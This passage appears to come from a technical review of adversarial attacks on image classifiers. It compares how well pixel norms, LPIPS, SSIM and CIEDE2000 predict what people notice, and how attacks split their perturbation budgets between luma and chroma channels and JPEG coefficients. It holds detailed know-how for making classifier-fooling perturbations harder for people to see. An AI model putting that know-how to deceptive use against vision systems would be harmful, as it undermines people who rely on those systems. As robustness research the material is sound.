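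### Equal norms, unequal visibility

In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter asked people to classify images from attacks that limit the L0 norm (the number of changed values), the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm. People could give different answers for images at the same distance from the original, so a small norm does not guarantee that a picture still looks the same. A picture can also look the same when the norm is large. Sielmann compared two copies of an ImageNet photograph, one shifted sideways and one in greyscale. The shifted copy looks more like the original, but its L2 distance from the original is more than four times that of the greyscale copy (10,416 against 2,375).

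In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) objected that Sharif and colleagues had used thumbnails, and that people notice a change to a normal-sized picture well before it affects how they classify it. They therefore measured how strong a change must be for people to notice it. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed every attention check. Each participant saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, strengthened a perturbation step by step with an arrow key, and stopped when the picture first looked different. Each photograph had ten perturbations. Two came from FGSM and PGD, and the other eight changed a chosen set of colour values by equal amounts.

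Those eight allow a test of every Lp norm at once. If a perturbation changes $s$ colour values by $a$ levels each, then

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_p=(s\,a^p)^{1/p}=a\,s^{1/p}.$$

Two perturbations with the same $s$ and the same $a$ have equal norms for every $p$, so if any of these norms matched perception, people would notice both at the same $a$. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat image. The median participant noticed the change at 37 levels when those values lay around the eyes and at 62 when they were scattered at random, a difference that no choice of $p$ can account for.

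Some norms still approximate human perception better than others. A perfect measure would have the same value for every just-noticeable image, so Sen and colleagues looked for the measure that varied least. This was the 3-norm, which they compared with other Lp norms, SSIM, a distance between the two images' histograms, and the distance between their features in Inception v3. The result is weak evidence for adopting the 3-norm, because the experiment used three photographs and mostly artificial perturbations, and did not include CIEDE2000 or LPIPS. The ranking also depends on how the measures are scaled. Sen and colleagues divided each by its value for an all-black image, which favours any measure that is small for all slight changes.

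Their data on the macaw image show how poorly L2 distance can match what people notice. The median participant noticed PGD noise at an L2 distance of about 1,049, but noticed a uniform loss of contrast across the image only at 4,402. Over the image's 268,203 colour values, these distances correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 2 levels for the noise and 8.5 levels for the contrast loss.

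The Inception v3 features went wrong in a different way. When people just noticed the change, the median feature distance was 1.8 for randomly placed red dots and 13.6 for PGD noise. PGD had computed that noise to mislead Inception v3 itself, so a distance taken from a neural network can be large because the attack works. LPIPS normally uses a different network from the one under attack, which may weaken the effect. However, *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal, 2023) found that imperceptible changes could reverse the judgments of every metric tested, including LPIPS.

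The evidence against L-infinity extends to recent attacks. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a study of attacks on models that take in both images and text, ten participants each looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks with the same L-infinity bound of 16 levels. When asked to pick the 20 that looked most altered, they chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures rank the attacks but are not detection rates, because every participant had to pick half the images, so the four figures must average about 50%.

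Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, found a similar problem with L2 and with a dissimilarity score derived from SSIM. For each attack, they surveyed 110 online workers about 100 faces, some altered and some not. For one attack, with an average L2 length of 6.7, the majority vote was correct on 54% of faces, about what guessing would achieve. Another attack had almost the same L2 length, 6.6, and almost the same dissimilarity score, but the majority was correct on 68%. With 100 faces per attack, this gap is only suggestive. They also concluded that no attack was both completely successful and invisible, though the first came very close, with a success rate of 99.8%.

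### LPIPS and timed comparisons

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, ran a larger study and tested LPIPS directly. Online participants saw two images for one second each, separated by a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and said whether the images were the same. In most pairs, one image was an ImageNet photograph and the other an altered copy. The study measured how visible the alterations were by the share of "different" answers. Participants called identical images different 4.1% of the time.

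The study covered seven attacks, each at three strengths, and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Two attacks limited the L2 or L-infinity norm, one changed JPEG coefficients, one moved pixels, one recoloured the image, and two limited LPIPS. Laidlaw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between each attack's average LPIPS distance and its visibility when AlexNet supplied the features. Even a network with random weights did better than L2, so part of the advantage seems to come from comparing neighbourhoods of pixels, regardless of training.

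These answers made it possible to plot success rate against the visibility people reported, without needing a metric for the horizontal axis. Among the five attacks that did not use LPIPS, the L2 attack was the strongest relative to its visibility. However, each attack was tested on a classifier trained to resist that particular attack, so a high success rate could mean a strong attack or a weak defence.

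### Sielmann's benchmark

Sielmann compared five metrics on three sets of human judgments. For the first set, collected in 2018 to develop LPIPS, Richard Zhang and colleagues asked people which of two distorted image patches was closer to the original. The distortions included blur, shifts, noise and the output of image-processing networks, but no adversarial attacks.

A metric's score on each example is the fraction of people who chose the version to which it gives the smaller distance. If 70% of people chose version A, a metric scores 0.7 if it gives A the smaller distance and 0.3 if it gives B the smaller distance. The expected score for a person chosen at random is $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Averaged over the whole set, the expected human score is 0.826, and tossing a coin would give 0.5. A metric that always matched the majority would score higher than the human average.

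The other two sets contain same-or-different judgments, one for ordinary distortions and one for the adversarial images from Laidlaw and colleagues. Sielmann correlated each metric's distance with the share of people who called the images the same. The correlations are negative because a larger distance should mean fewer "same" answers, so the table gives their absolute values.

| Metric | Closer version, ordinary distortions: score | Same or different, ordinary distortions: correlation | Same or different, adversarial images: correlation |
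|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.681 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| RGB L2 | 0.687 | 0.465 | 0.616 |
| CIELAB, pooled by L2 | 0.705 | 0.438 | 0.570 |
| CIEDE2000, pooled by L2 | 0.697 | 0.482 | 0.573 |
| LPIPS | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| Expected human score | 0.826 | | |

LPIPS agrees best with human observers in every column. On the first set, its score is about 80% of the way from chance to the expected human score, while the other metrics are between 55% and 63% of the way. LPIPS had an advantage on this set because Sielmann had trained its weights on another part of the same collection, with the same kinds of distortion. It also came first on the adversarial images, where it had no such advantage.

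On adversarial images, RGB L2 correlates better with people's answers than CIEDE2000 does (0.616 versus 0.573), although CIEDE2000 is slightly ahead on ordinary distortions (0.697 versus 0.687). Sielmann had expected RGB L2 to do much worse. His explanation is that a metric's performance depends on how the test images were made. If the attacks perturbed RGB values, RGB distance could be a decent measure of their strength. It might do worse on images perturbed in another colour space, such as YCbCr.

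This explanation is plausible but only partly fits the data. The L2 and L-infinity attacks work on RGB values, as do the two that limit LPIPS. But the set also includes attacks that recolour the image, move pixels or alter JPEG coefficients, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that Lp norms give these changes very different distances. Another possible explanation is that CIEDE2000 overstates pixel-sized colour noise because it is based on experiments with large, even patches. Sielmann's correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

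An experiment could test which metric agrees better with human observers on adversarial images. Sielmann suggested perturbing images in different colour channels and asking participants which version looks closer to the original. Without such data, if a luma attack scores better on CIEDE2000 and one that also uses chroma scores better on LPIPS, the benchmark gives only indirect evidence for choosing between the metrics. LPIPS has the better record overall, but these tests were not designed to check how it weighs brightness against colour.

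### Why averages agree better than single images

Laidlaw and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.94 between LPIPS and human judgments, while Sielmann found 0.688 using judgments from the same study. Part of the gap arises because Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet without learned weights and Sielmann used VGG16 with them. The larger part probably arises because Laidlaw and colleagues correlated averages for whole attacks, while Sielmann correlated values for individual image pairs.

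Averaging helps because it cancels errors that LPIPS makes in opposite directions on different photographs, such as overrating noise in one and underrating it in another. It also evens out random variation in the human answers. The 2,800 pairs received 14,000 answers, or about five each. If half of all people would call a pair different, the share among five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so even a perfect metric could not correlate perfectly with the shares for individual pairs.

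The range of distortion also matters. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) obtained far higher correlations for single images. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs and altered each with six attacks at five strengths, producing 360 adversarial images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 observers saw each one next to its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). SSIM's correlation with the average ratings was 0.936, and the best metric, Most Apparent Distortion (MAD), reached 0.977.

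Each image had 18 ratings, so the human scores were much steadier than in the timed study. But Fezza and colleagues chose the settings to cover the whole scale, so the images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged. The largest FGSM budget was 200 times the smallest, and almost any metric can distinguish images made with those two budgets.

To see how much this matters, suppose a metric predicts ratings with errors of a fixed size. If $V$ is the variance in ratings that the metric explains and $E$ is the variance of its errors, then

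$$r^2=\frac{V}{V+E}.$$

A correlation of 0.936 means that $V$, the variance of the predicted ratings, is about seven times $E$, the variance of the errors. If we keep only images whose predicted ratings cover a fifth of the original range, $V$ shrinks by a factor of 25 and the correlation falls to about 0.47, although the metric is as accurate as before. Comparisons between attacks usually take place within such a narrow range, because attacks that ruin the image are of little interest. A high correlation over the full range is therefore weak evidence that a metric can separate two faint perturbations.

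### Six attacks that people noticed

The SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues tested metrics on six newer attacks, using about 34,600 ratings from 346 participants. Three of the attacks change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which are image generators that can redraw a photograph with small differences. None of them limits an Lp norm. All six targeted a ResNet-50 classifier with adversarial training, which forces an attacker to make larger changes than an undefended network would.

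Participants saw one image at a time, without the original for comparison. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from a single attack, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Fazlija and colleagues had decided to call an attack imperceptible if its average rating was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. They used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the two averages are this close. The usual test for a difference would be too lenient, because a small study can miss a difference that exists.

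| Attack | Success rate | Rating, altered | Rating, real | Ratings per altered image | Best metric and its correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv (colour) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | about 9 | TOPIQ, 0.46 |
| cAdv (colour) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | about 3 | PieAPP, 0.17 |
| NCF (colour) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | about 2 | PSNR, 0.15 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | about 2 | TOPIQ, 0.27 |
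| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | about 10 | TOPIQ, 0.10 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | about 2 | TOPIQ, 0.14 |

All six attacks failed the test. The gaps leave little doubt that people noticed, although failing to prove equivalence does not by itself prove that they did. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, is 1.1 points, more than five times the permitted margin, and the largest is 2.7. A seventh experiment tested an attack designed to transfer between networks, which had a gap of 1.0 and fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of images.

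Across the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues compare, the more successful ones tend to be easier to spot, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between success against the classifier and visibility. AdvPP has the lowest success rate and is the hardest to spot, while NCF has the highest and is the easiest. This suggests a trade-off, although the researchers write that success does not correlate with imperceptibility. Six attacks are too few to settle the question.

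Fazlija and colleagues then checked 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original, including LPIPS, SSIM, PSNR, MAD and TOPIQ. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each metric's scores and the images' average human ratings. TOPIQ was the best on four of the six attacks, but its correlation ranged from 0.46 on SemAdv to slightly below zero on cAdv. MAD, which had reached 0.977 in the laboratory, was not the best on any attack. SSIM did worst on SemAdv, at 0.07, which would fit its known weakness with colour, since SemAdv shifts hue and saturation. None of the 15 metrics was a colour-difference formula such as CIEDE2000.

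Some of these correlations are low because the images had too few ratings. The 61 participants in the NCF experiment gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, an average of fewer than two per image, and an average of so few opinions is hard for any metric to predict. Too few ratings cannot explain the AdvPP results, where the best correlation was only 0.10 even though each image had about ten ratings.

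The metrics probably disagree with people largely because of the kinds of changes these attacks make. AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms things in the background, while ACA produces a new picture that only loosely resembles the original. A metric's formula or training data determines how it weighs, say, noise against blur, but nothing guarantees that it will sensibly weigh a bent fence or a face with too little detail. Scores that compare whole collections of images did even worse. A ranking that combined eight collection-level and single-image scores put NCF first, though people found it the easiest to spot.

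OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, did somewhat better as a first filter when Fazlija and colleagues gave it the same rating task. It gave negative ratings to about nine in ten images from four of the attacks, but to only 61% of those from ACA and 29% from AdvPP. So it was least useful for the attacks that people also found hard.

### What each task asks of an observer

The correlations in SCOOTER are also low because the metrics measure the distance between two images, while the participants saw only one and judged whether it looked genuine. If an attack turns a red car into a convincing blue one, the image is far from its original but may still pass as real, in which case the large distance and the high rating are both correct.

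People also doubted pictures that no one had altered. Real photographs in SCOOTER averaged only 0.6 to 1.0 on a scale that goes up to 2. The averages were lowest in the experiments with AdvPP and ACA, whose altered images were among the harder ones to identify. People seem to have become more suspicious of all the images, which makes the gap between the ratings of real and altered images more informative than either rating alone.

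Side-by-side viewing most closely matches what a distance metric calculates. Observers can compare the same detail in both images for as long as the task allows, and may notice a colour shift they would have accepted without the original. The rating scale also matters. Fezza and colleagues asked how annoying the damage was, which is a different question from whether it was visible.

In a timed comparison, the observer has to remember the first image, and the blank screen between images removes the flicker that would otherwise draw attention to a changed spot. People may therefore miss faint or local changes that they would notice side by side. The experiment by Sen and colleagues had no time limit, and participants could watch the change grow and step back to the original, which probably encouraged them to notice small differences. They could therefore notice a perturbation that people would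 miss in the timed test.

Instructions and answer options also affect the results. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a machine-learning background compared altered images with their originals and could answer that both looked clean. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs for one attack that changes a small patch of the picture, and in 94.5% for another. If they had been forced to choose left or right, guessing would have raised the 4.2% to about 50%.

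Some surveys also show people what to look for. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues began theirs with a strongly attacked face, and the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) began with an image perturbed by 8/255, the highest level tested. SCOOTER's practice images came from an ordinary photo editor, so participants knew that alterations existed but had not seen examples of the attack they would judge.

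## How is a budget set for each colour channel?

An attacker who wants to favour luma over chroma has to quantify that preference. Published attacks do this in several ways, and their numbers are hard to compare because a budget of 8 permits different changes in RGB, YCbCr and JPEG coefficients.

### One bound for red, green and blue

The ordinary L-infinity budget applies the same limit to all three colours,

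$$|\delta_R|\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\delta_G|\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\delta_B|\le\varepsilon,$$

and leaves the split between luma and chroma open. With $\varepsilon=8$, the attacker can raise luma by 8 levels by raising all three colours, or raise Cb by 8 by raising blue and lowering red and green. No pixel can have both changes in full, because one needs red and green to rise and the other needs them to fall.

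Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, distinguish between the perturbations that a budget permits and where the optimiser uses that budget. Under a common RGB bound, the split between channels depends heavily on where the optimiser uses it. FGSM, for example, changes every colour value by the full $\varepsilon$. If the signs of these changes were independent across the three colours, a budget of 8 would produce typical (root-mean-square) changes of 5.3 levels in Y, 5.0 in Cb and 5.3 in Cr, almost an even split. Pestana and colleagues found more of the change in luma than in either chroma channel, so the gradients for red, green and blue must tend to have the same sign.

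### Separate bounds on Y, Cb and Cr

An absolute budget gives each channel a fixed number of levels, whatever the image contains:

$$|\Delta Y|\le\varepsilon_Y,\qquad |\Delta C_b|\le\varepsilon_{Cb},\qquad |\Delta C_r|\le\varepsilon_{Cr}.$$

A luma-only attack sets the two chroma bounds to zero. To use such bounds, Sielmann treats the three channels as separate variables, each with its own step size and limit. The conversion to RGB becomes part of the network, so the gradient for each channel follows from the conversion formulas. If $g_R$, $g_G$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for the three colours, then

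$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial Y}=g_R+g_G+g_B,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial C_b}=1.772\,g_B-0.344\,g_G,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial C_r}=1.402\,g_R-0.714\,g_G .$$

Equal bounds on the colour channels allow different amounts of change in perceived colour. The table shows how a pixel changes when one channel rises by 8 levels, before any clipping or rounding. The last column gives the CIEDE2000 colour difference for a uniform mid-grey.

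| Channel raised by 8 | Change in R, G, B | L2 length | Visible effect on grey | CIEDE2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | +8, +8, +8 | 13.9 | lighter | 2.9 |
| Cb | 0, −2.8, +14.2 | 14.4 | bluer | 8.9 |
| Cr | +11.2, −5.7, 0 | 12.6 | redder | 9.0 |

The three changes are nearly the same size in L2 norm but differ in L-infinity norm, since the Cb change moves blue by 14 levels. If all three channels use their full 8 levels at once, blue can move by 22 levels, red by 19 and green by 16. An attack with a bound of 8 on each YCbCr channel can therefore change RGB values by much more than one with an RGB bound of 8.

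On flat grey, the CIEDE2000 colour difference is about three times as large for either chroma change as for the luma change. The ratio would usually be smaller on a saturated colour, and it may be misleading for pixel-sized noise.

Pestana and colleagues reach a luma-only perturbation by a different route. Their attack takes a small signed step in RGB, 0.0001 of the full range, and converts the result to YCbCr. It keeps the new Y, restores the original Cb and Cr, converts back and repeats. This sounds equivalent to optimising luma directly, but it isn't. The luma part of a signed RGB step is

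$$\Delta Y=\alpha\,(0.299\,s_R+0.587\,s_G+0.114\,s_B),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and each $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Green's weight exceeds the other two combined (0.587 against 0.413), so luma always moves in the direction of green's sign. Suppose the gradients are −2 for red, +1 for green and −2 for blue. They add up to −3, so darkening the pixel would increase the classifier's loss, yet this procedure brightens it slightly. An attack that fails after discarding chroma may therefore have taken poor luma steps, which is a different problem from having too little luma budget.

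Recent work on protecting images from AI tools also sets budgets by perceptual channel. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) limits changes to CIELAB's $a^*$ and $b^*$ before a final clip to an RGB bound. *Uncolorable Examples* (Nii, Waseda and colleagues, 2025) bounds the change to greyscale pictures at 16/255, which is in effect a luminance-only budget.

### Scaling the colour noise after the attack

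Aksoy and Temizel (2019), in *Attack Type Agnostic Perceptual Enhancement of Adversarial Images*, start from a perturbation that an existing attack has already computed. They convert it to YUV, a colour space with the same kind of luma channel as YCbCr and two colour-difference channels on another scale, and multiply the colour part by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta Y'=\Delta Y,\qquad \Delta U'=\alpha\,\Delta U,\qquad \Delta V'=\alpha\,\Delta V .$$

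This is a scaled budget. It fixes how much of the colour noise survives, without limiting the overall size of the perturbation. Both colour channels record differences from luma, so converting back to RGB gives a simple blend for each colour $c$:

$$\delta'_c=\alpha\,\delta_c+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta Y .$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ leaves the colour of the noise unchanged, and setting $\alpha=0$ makes the noise grey. For example, if the attack raises a pixel's blue value by 8 and leaves red and green unchanged, luma rises by 0.9. At $\alpha=0.5$, blue rises by 4.5 and the other two by 0.5 each. At $\alpha=0$, all three rise by 0.9. Luma rises by the same amount in each case, so scaling removes colour noise without increasing the change in brightness.

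The weakened perturbation may no longer fool the network, so Aksoy and Temizel run the underlying attack at different strengths and keep the successful image with the smallest RGB L2 distance. For FGSM, they lower the strength in steps of 0.025 until the attack fails. A stronger initial attack adds more luma noise, and the scaling then removes part of the chroma noise, so budget moves from chroma to luma only through this search. The best $\alpha$ varied with the attack, from 0.2 for a momentum-based version of BIM to 0.6 or 0.8 for Carlini and Wagner's.

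Aksoy and Temizel also weaken the noise towards the edges of the picture, using a bell-shaped weight with a standard deviation of 190 pixels. On a 299 × 299 image, the weight at the middle of an edge is about 0.73 of its value at the centre, and in a corner about 0.54. Even $\alpha=1$ therefore gives a smaller perturbation than the original attack. Comparing the other values of $\alpha$ with $\alpha=1$, rather than with the original attack, isolates the effect of colour.

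### Limits relative to each JPEG coefficient

JPEG divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 DCT coefficients, one for each pattern of horizontal and vertical frequency. An absolute budget would allow each coefficient the same change. Sielmann found this hard to control, because coefficients differ so much in size, and replaced it with a relative budget. Sielmann and Stelldinger (2024), in *Adversarial perturbations straight on JPEG coefficients*, published a peer-reviewed paper on attacks of this kind. For a coefficient $c$, the limit is

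$$|\Delta c|\le \varepsilon\,\lambda\,\max(|c|,1),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget for the channel and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is a weight for the frequency. Here $\lambda$ is 1.

Take a luma coefficient of 40 and a chroma coefficient of 6, with $\varepsilon=0.25$ for both channels:

$$0.25\times40=10,\qquad\qquad 0.25\times6=1.5 .$$

The luma coefficient can range from 30 to 50 (±10) and the chroma coefficient from 4.5 to 7.5 (±1.5). We can convert these limits to pixel values at JPEG quality 100, where each coefficient unit has its full precision. The DCT preserves L2 length and each block has 64 pixels, so changing one luma coefficient by 10 produces a root-mean-square change of $10/\sqrt{64}=1.25$ levels in the block's luma. Changing one chroma coefficient by 1.5 produces a change of only 0.19 levels.

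The rule applies the same percentage to luma and chroma, so both coefficients can change by 25%. But photographs usually vary less in colour than in brightness, so their chroma coefficients are smaller and can change less in absolute terms. Setting equal relative budgets for all three channels therefore allows larger changes to luma. Sielmann also tested budgets in which chroma received a fraction of luma's $\varepsilon$. With a fraction of one half, the limits in the example would be 10 for luma and 0.75 for chroma. When Sielmann used absolute budgets instead, attacks on all channels compared much less favourably with luma-only attacks, so part of any apparent advantage for luma can come from how the budget is defined.

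The relative rule also allows larger chroma changes in colourful areas than in grey ones. JPEG measures Cb and Cr from their neutral value of 128, so the coefficient for a block's average colour is near zero in grey areas and large in colourful ones. If a block's Cb averages 25 levels away from neutral, that coefficient is 200. A budget of 0.25 lets it change by 50, which shifts the whole block by about 6 levels. In a grey block, the same budget permits almost no shift. This roughly matches CIEDE2000, which gives less weight to differences between saturated colours.

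The minimum of 1 in the formula allows coefficients of zero to change. Sielmann also tried a version without this minimum, which keeps the zeros fixed. At lower quality, JPEG divides each coefficient by a larger step before rounding it, so the minimum of one stored unit allows a larger change. In Sielmann's tables for quality 75, the step for one horizontal frequency is 12 in luma and 50 in chroma. With $\varepsilon=1$, a stored zero can move by one unit in either channel, so the rule allows a larger change in chroma (typically 6.25 levels) than in luma (typically 1.5 levels).

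### A share of the coefficients

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Centralized Perturbation*, control how many coefficients in each channel the attack may change. They transform each channel with a DCT, arrange the coefficients in 8 × 8 groups and multiply every group by a mask of zeros and ones. The shares are

$$r_Y=0.9,\qquad r_{Cb}=r_{Cr}=0.05 .$$

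With the rounding in their published code, this keeps 57 of the 64 mask positions in luma and four in each chroma channel. (Taken literally, the formula printed in the paper would keep only the highest-ranked tenth of the luma positions, but the code keeps the highest-ranked nine tenths.) A coefficient-share budget limits which coefficients can change but not by how much, so Wu and colleagues also need an ordinary L-infinity bound.

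They adjust that bound to make up for the coefficients they discard. If the original attack has a bound of $\varepsilon_0$, theirs has

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon_0}{(r_Y+r_{Cb}+r_{Cr})/3}.$$

The average share is one third, so a bound of 8/255 becomes 24/255. The two budgets are equal, as Wu and colleagues describe them, only if the budget is the number of coefficients multiplied by the permitted size of each change. In L-infinity, the new budget is three times as large. The L2 length can also grow. If a perturbation is spread evenly over all coefficients, keeping a third of them divides its L2 length by $\sqrt3$, and tripling what remains makes it $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times as long as the original. A higher success rate under this rule could therefore reflect a larger perturbation as well as a better allocation.

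### What clipping, rounding and subsampling change

All these formulas describe an intended perturbation. The saved image can contain a different one, because pixel values must lie between 0 and 255.

Suppose an attack tries to raise Cb alone by 8 at a pixel whose blue value is already 250. Blue should rise by 14.2 but can rise by only 5 before it reaches the maximum of 255, while green still falls by 2.8. In YCbCr, the result is a rise of only 3.4 in Cb, with a fall of 1.0 in Y and a rise of 0.7 in Cr. Similarly, a luma-only attack that tries to raise Y by 8 at this pixel raises red and green by 8 but blue by only 5, which lowers Cb by 1.5. *The Human Visual System and Adversarial AI* (2020) notes that an attempt to change colour at constant luma ignores clipping. The effect should be greatest in very bright, very dark or strongly saturated areas, so an average over a whole photograph can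 hide it.

Rounding matters most for small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner optimise with continuous values and then round each colour value to the nearest whole level. They found that rounding rarely affects FGSM with a budget of a tenth of the range, but they could not ignore it for their own much smaller perturbations. Plain rounding discards any change below 0.5 levels, and the L2 length of 0.92 that Zhao and colleagues measured on 299 × 299 photographs corresponds to a typical change of about 0.45 levels per colour value.

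Rounding also affects the channels differently. If the original values are whole numbers, a luma change of 0.4 disappears because it moves each colour by 0.4, which rounds to 0. A Cb change of 0.4 moves blue by 0.71, which rounds to 1, and green by −0.14, which rounds to 0. After rounding, the pixel's Cb has changed by 0.5 and its luma has changed by an unintended 0.11.

Attackers can choose the rounding direction more carefully. Carlini and Wagner restore a failed attack by changing one pixel value at a time. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide which whole number to use, and *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice for the whole image as an optimisation problem. Even if each of $n$ values can only be rounded up or down, there are $2^n$ possible images. These methods aim to preserve the attack's success, so they may shift the balance between luma and chroma.

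Sielmann's method rounds the JPEG coefficients instead, because the attacker saves a JPEG file and the classifier can use the decoded colours without rounding them. The chroma coefficient of 6 in the worked example therefore has to change by 1 or 2 rather than 1.5. With the same budget of 0.25, coefficients of 0 or 1 can move by at most 0.25, so they always round back to their original values. Many chroma coefficients are this small, so at low budgets rounding strengthens the preference for luma. Sielmann also tried rounding some coefficients in the direction of the gradient, which helped the one-step attack slightly and made no difference to BIM.

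Chroma subsampling reduces the colour budget further. JPEG commonly stores one Cb and one Cr value for every square of four pixels, while luma keeps full resolution. If the attack adds independent noise of plus or minus 8 to Cb at each pixel, averaging four values halves the noise's typical size to 4. A fine checkerboard of +8 and −8 disappears, but a smooth tint survives almost unchanged. An attacker who expects subsampling therefore has reason to spread colour changes over larger areas.

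If the attack works on coefficients that JPEG has already subsampled, each chroma channel has only a quarter as many coefficients as luma, so luma accounts for two thirds of all coefficients instead of one third. Sielmann found that subsampling shifted the success-distance curves even without an adversarial change, because it altered the picture. The later experiments omitted subsampling to measure only the attack. That is sensible for comparing channels, but someone who expects the classifier to receive ordinary JPEG files may prefer to compare the altered image with a compressed copy of the original.

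### Fixed and learned allocations

With a fixed allocation, the experimenter chooses the channel bounds, the factor $\alpha$ or the shares in advance, and can then change one number and see how the success-distance curve changes. The disadvantage is that the same split applies to images as different as a grey street and a field of poppies, unless the rule depends on the image, as the relative budget does.

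Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches by fixing the channel shares by hand and learning which coefficients to keep within each channel. After each attack step, they score the mask positions by how much they help to mislead the network, and keep the highest-ranked ones for the next step. In their tests with the momentum-based attack, a fixed mask that keeps the low frequencies transferred nearly as well as the learned one. The learned mask did better on five of six target networks, by at most 2.6 percentage points, and slightly worse on the sixth.

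Shirian and Vadaei leave the permitted perturbations alone and add a reward for spending budget in useful places. Their attack has an average budget of 4/255 per colour value, with caps on individual values that centre on 12/255. Before the attack starts, they compute an importance score $M_i$ for each pixel from the network's gradient and scale the scores so that their average is 1. The attack then maximises its usual loss plus a term proportional to

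$$\sum_i (M_i-1)\,|\delta_i| .$$

The term rewards changes at pixels of above-average importance and penalises them elsewhere. Without subtracting 1, it would reward making any change larger. In tests on ten defended networks, ordinary attacks placed about 11% of the perturbation in the most important tenth of the image, while the guided attack placed 19% to 30% there. The guided attack's success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 points higher than the best matched attack's, although an attack specialised for this kind of budget was stronger in a separate comparison.

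Part of the gain came from distributing the perturbation unevenly, and the rest came from using the network's own importance scores. Comparing a learned allocation only with an even one would not separate these two effects. The same control would be useful for colour, to test whether a learned split between channels outperforms a fixed luma-heavy one. Neither method provides that test, because Wu and colleagues set the channel shares themselves, and Shirian and Vadaei give red, green and blue the same score at each pixel.

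## Does a luminance-heavy budget fool classifiers more efficiently?

A luminance-heavy budget usually fools classifiers more efficiently on photographs, though the size of the advantage depends on the metric. Under CIEDE2000, attacks that change only luma are more efficient than attacks on all three channels. Under LPIPS, the two perform similarly, and changing chroma slightly can help. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023, and nearly all used convolutional networks.

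### Where an RGB attack puts its change

Pestana and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs in RGB and measured how much of the perturbation fell into each YCbCr channel. For FGSM on the ResNet-50 network, with a budget of 0.01 of the full range, they report 6.40 for Y, 4.24 for Cb and 4.20 for Cr. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are largest in luma, whereas in RGB the three colours have equal shares.

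FGSM changes red, green and blue by the same amount whatever the gradient, so we can't learn anything about the network from the equal shares in RGB. The perturbation can favour luma only through the signs of these changes. The change at a pixel is pure luma if all three colours move in the same direction, and partly chroma otherwise.

The channel figures make it possible to estimate how often the signs agree. Suppose each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus, and any two of the three have correlation $\rho$. The mean squared changes are then

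$$\overline{\Delta Y^2}=\varepsilon^2(0.447+0.553\rho),\qquad \overline{\Delta C_b^2}=0.388\,\varepsilon^2(1-\rho),\qquad \overline{\Delta C_r^2}=0.432\,\varepsilon^2(1-\rho).$$

With independent signs ($\rho=0$), the typical luma change is 1.07 times the typical Cb change. Pestana and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 1.5, which requires a $\rho$ of about 0.3. All three colours would then change in the same direction at about half of the pixels, compared with a quarter by chance, which is a real but moderate tendency.

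However, the figures are odd. When Pestana and colleagues quadrupled the FGSM budget, their luma figures rose by only about a third. An iterative attack might leave part of a larger budget unused, but FGSM always uses all of it, so apart from clipping, the perturbation should have quadrupled in every channel.

One possible cause is a fixed error that has nothing to do with the attack, for instance from resizing or recompressing the images before the comparison. If $a$ is that error and $p$ is the attack's own contribution at the smaller budget, and the two are unrelated, their squares add:

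$$a^2+p^2=6.40^2,\qquad a^2+(4p)^2\approx 8.5^2 .$$

This gives $a\approx6.2$ and $p\approx1.5$, so the attack would account for only about 5% of the squared luma change at the smaller budget. Processing error would also explain why the figures are so large. On a scale from 0 to 1, a luma perturbation of 0.01 at every pixel of a 224 × 224 image has an L2 length of only 2.24, well short of 6.40. If this guess about the cause is right, the ratio of 1.5 mostly reflects the processing error, which would probably also be larger in luma because photographs vary more in brightness than in colour.

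Even a sound ratio would show only how an attack distributes its change across channels, not which channel fools classifiers most efficiently. Pestana and colleagues' second experiment tests efficiency more directly. They computed perturbations for luma alone and report higher fooling rates at the same perturbation magnitude, even though their procedure always moves luma in the direction of green's sign, which should weaken the attack. However, they compared attacks at equal magnitude, not at equal visible distortion.

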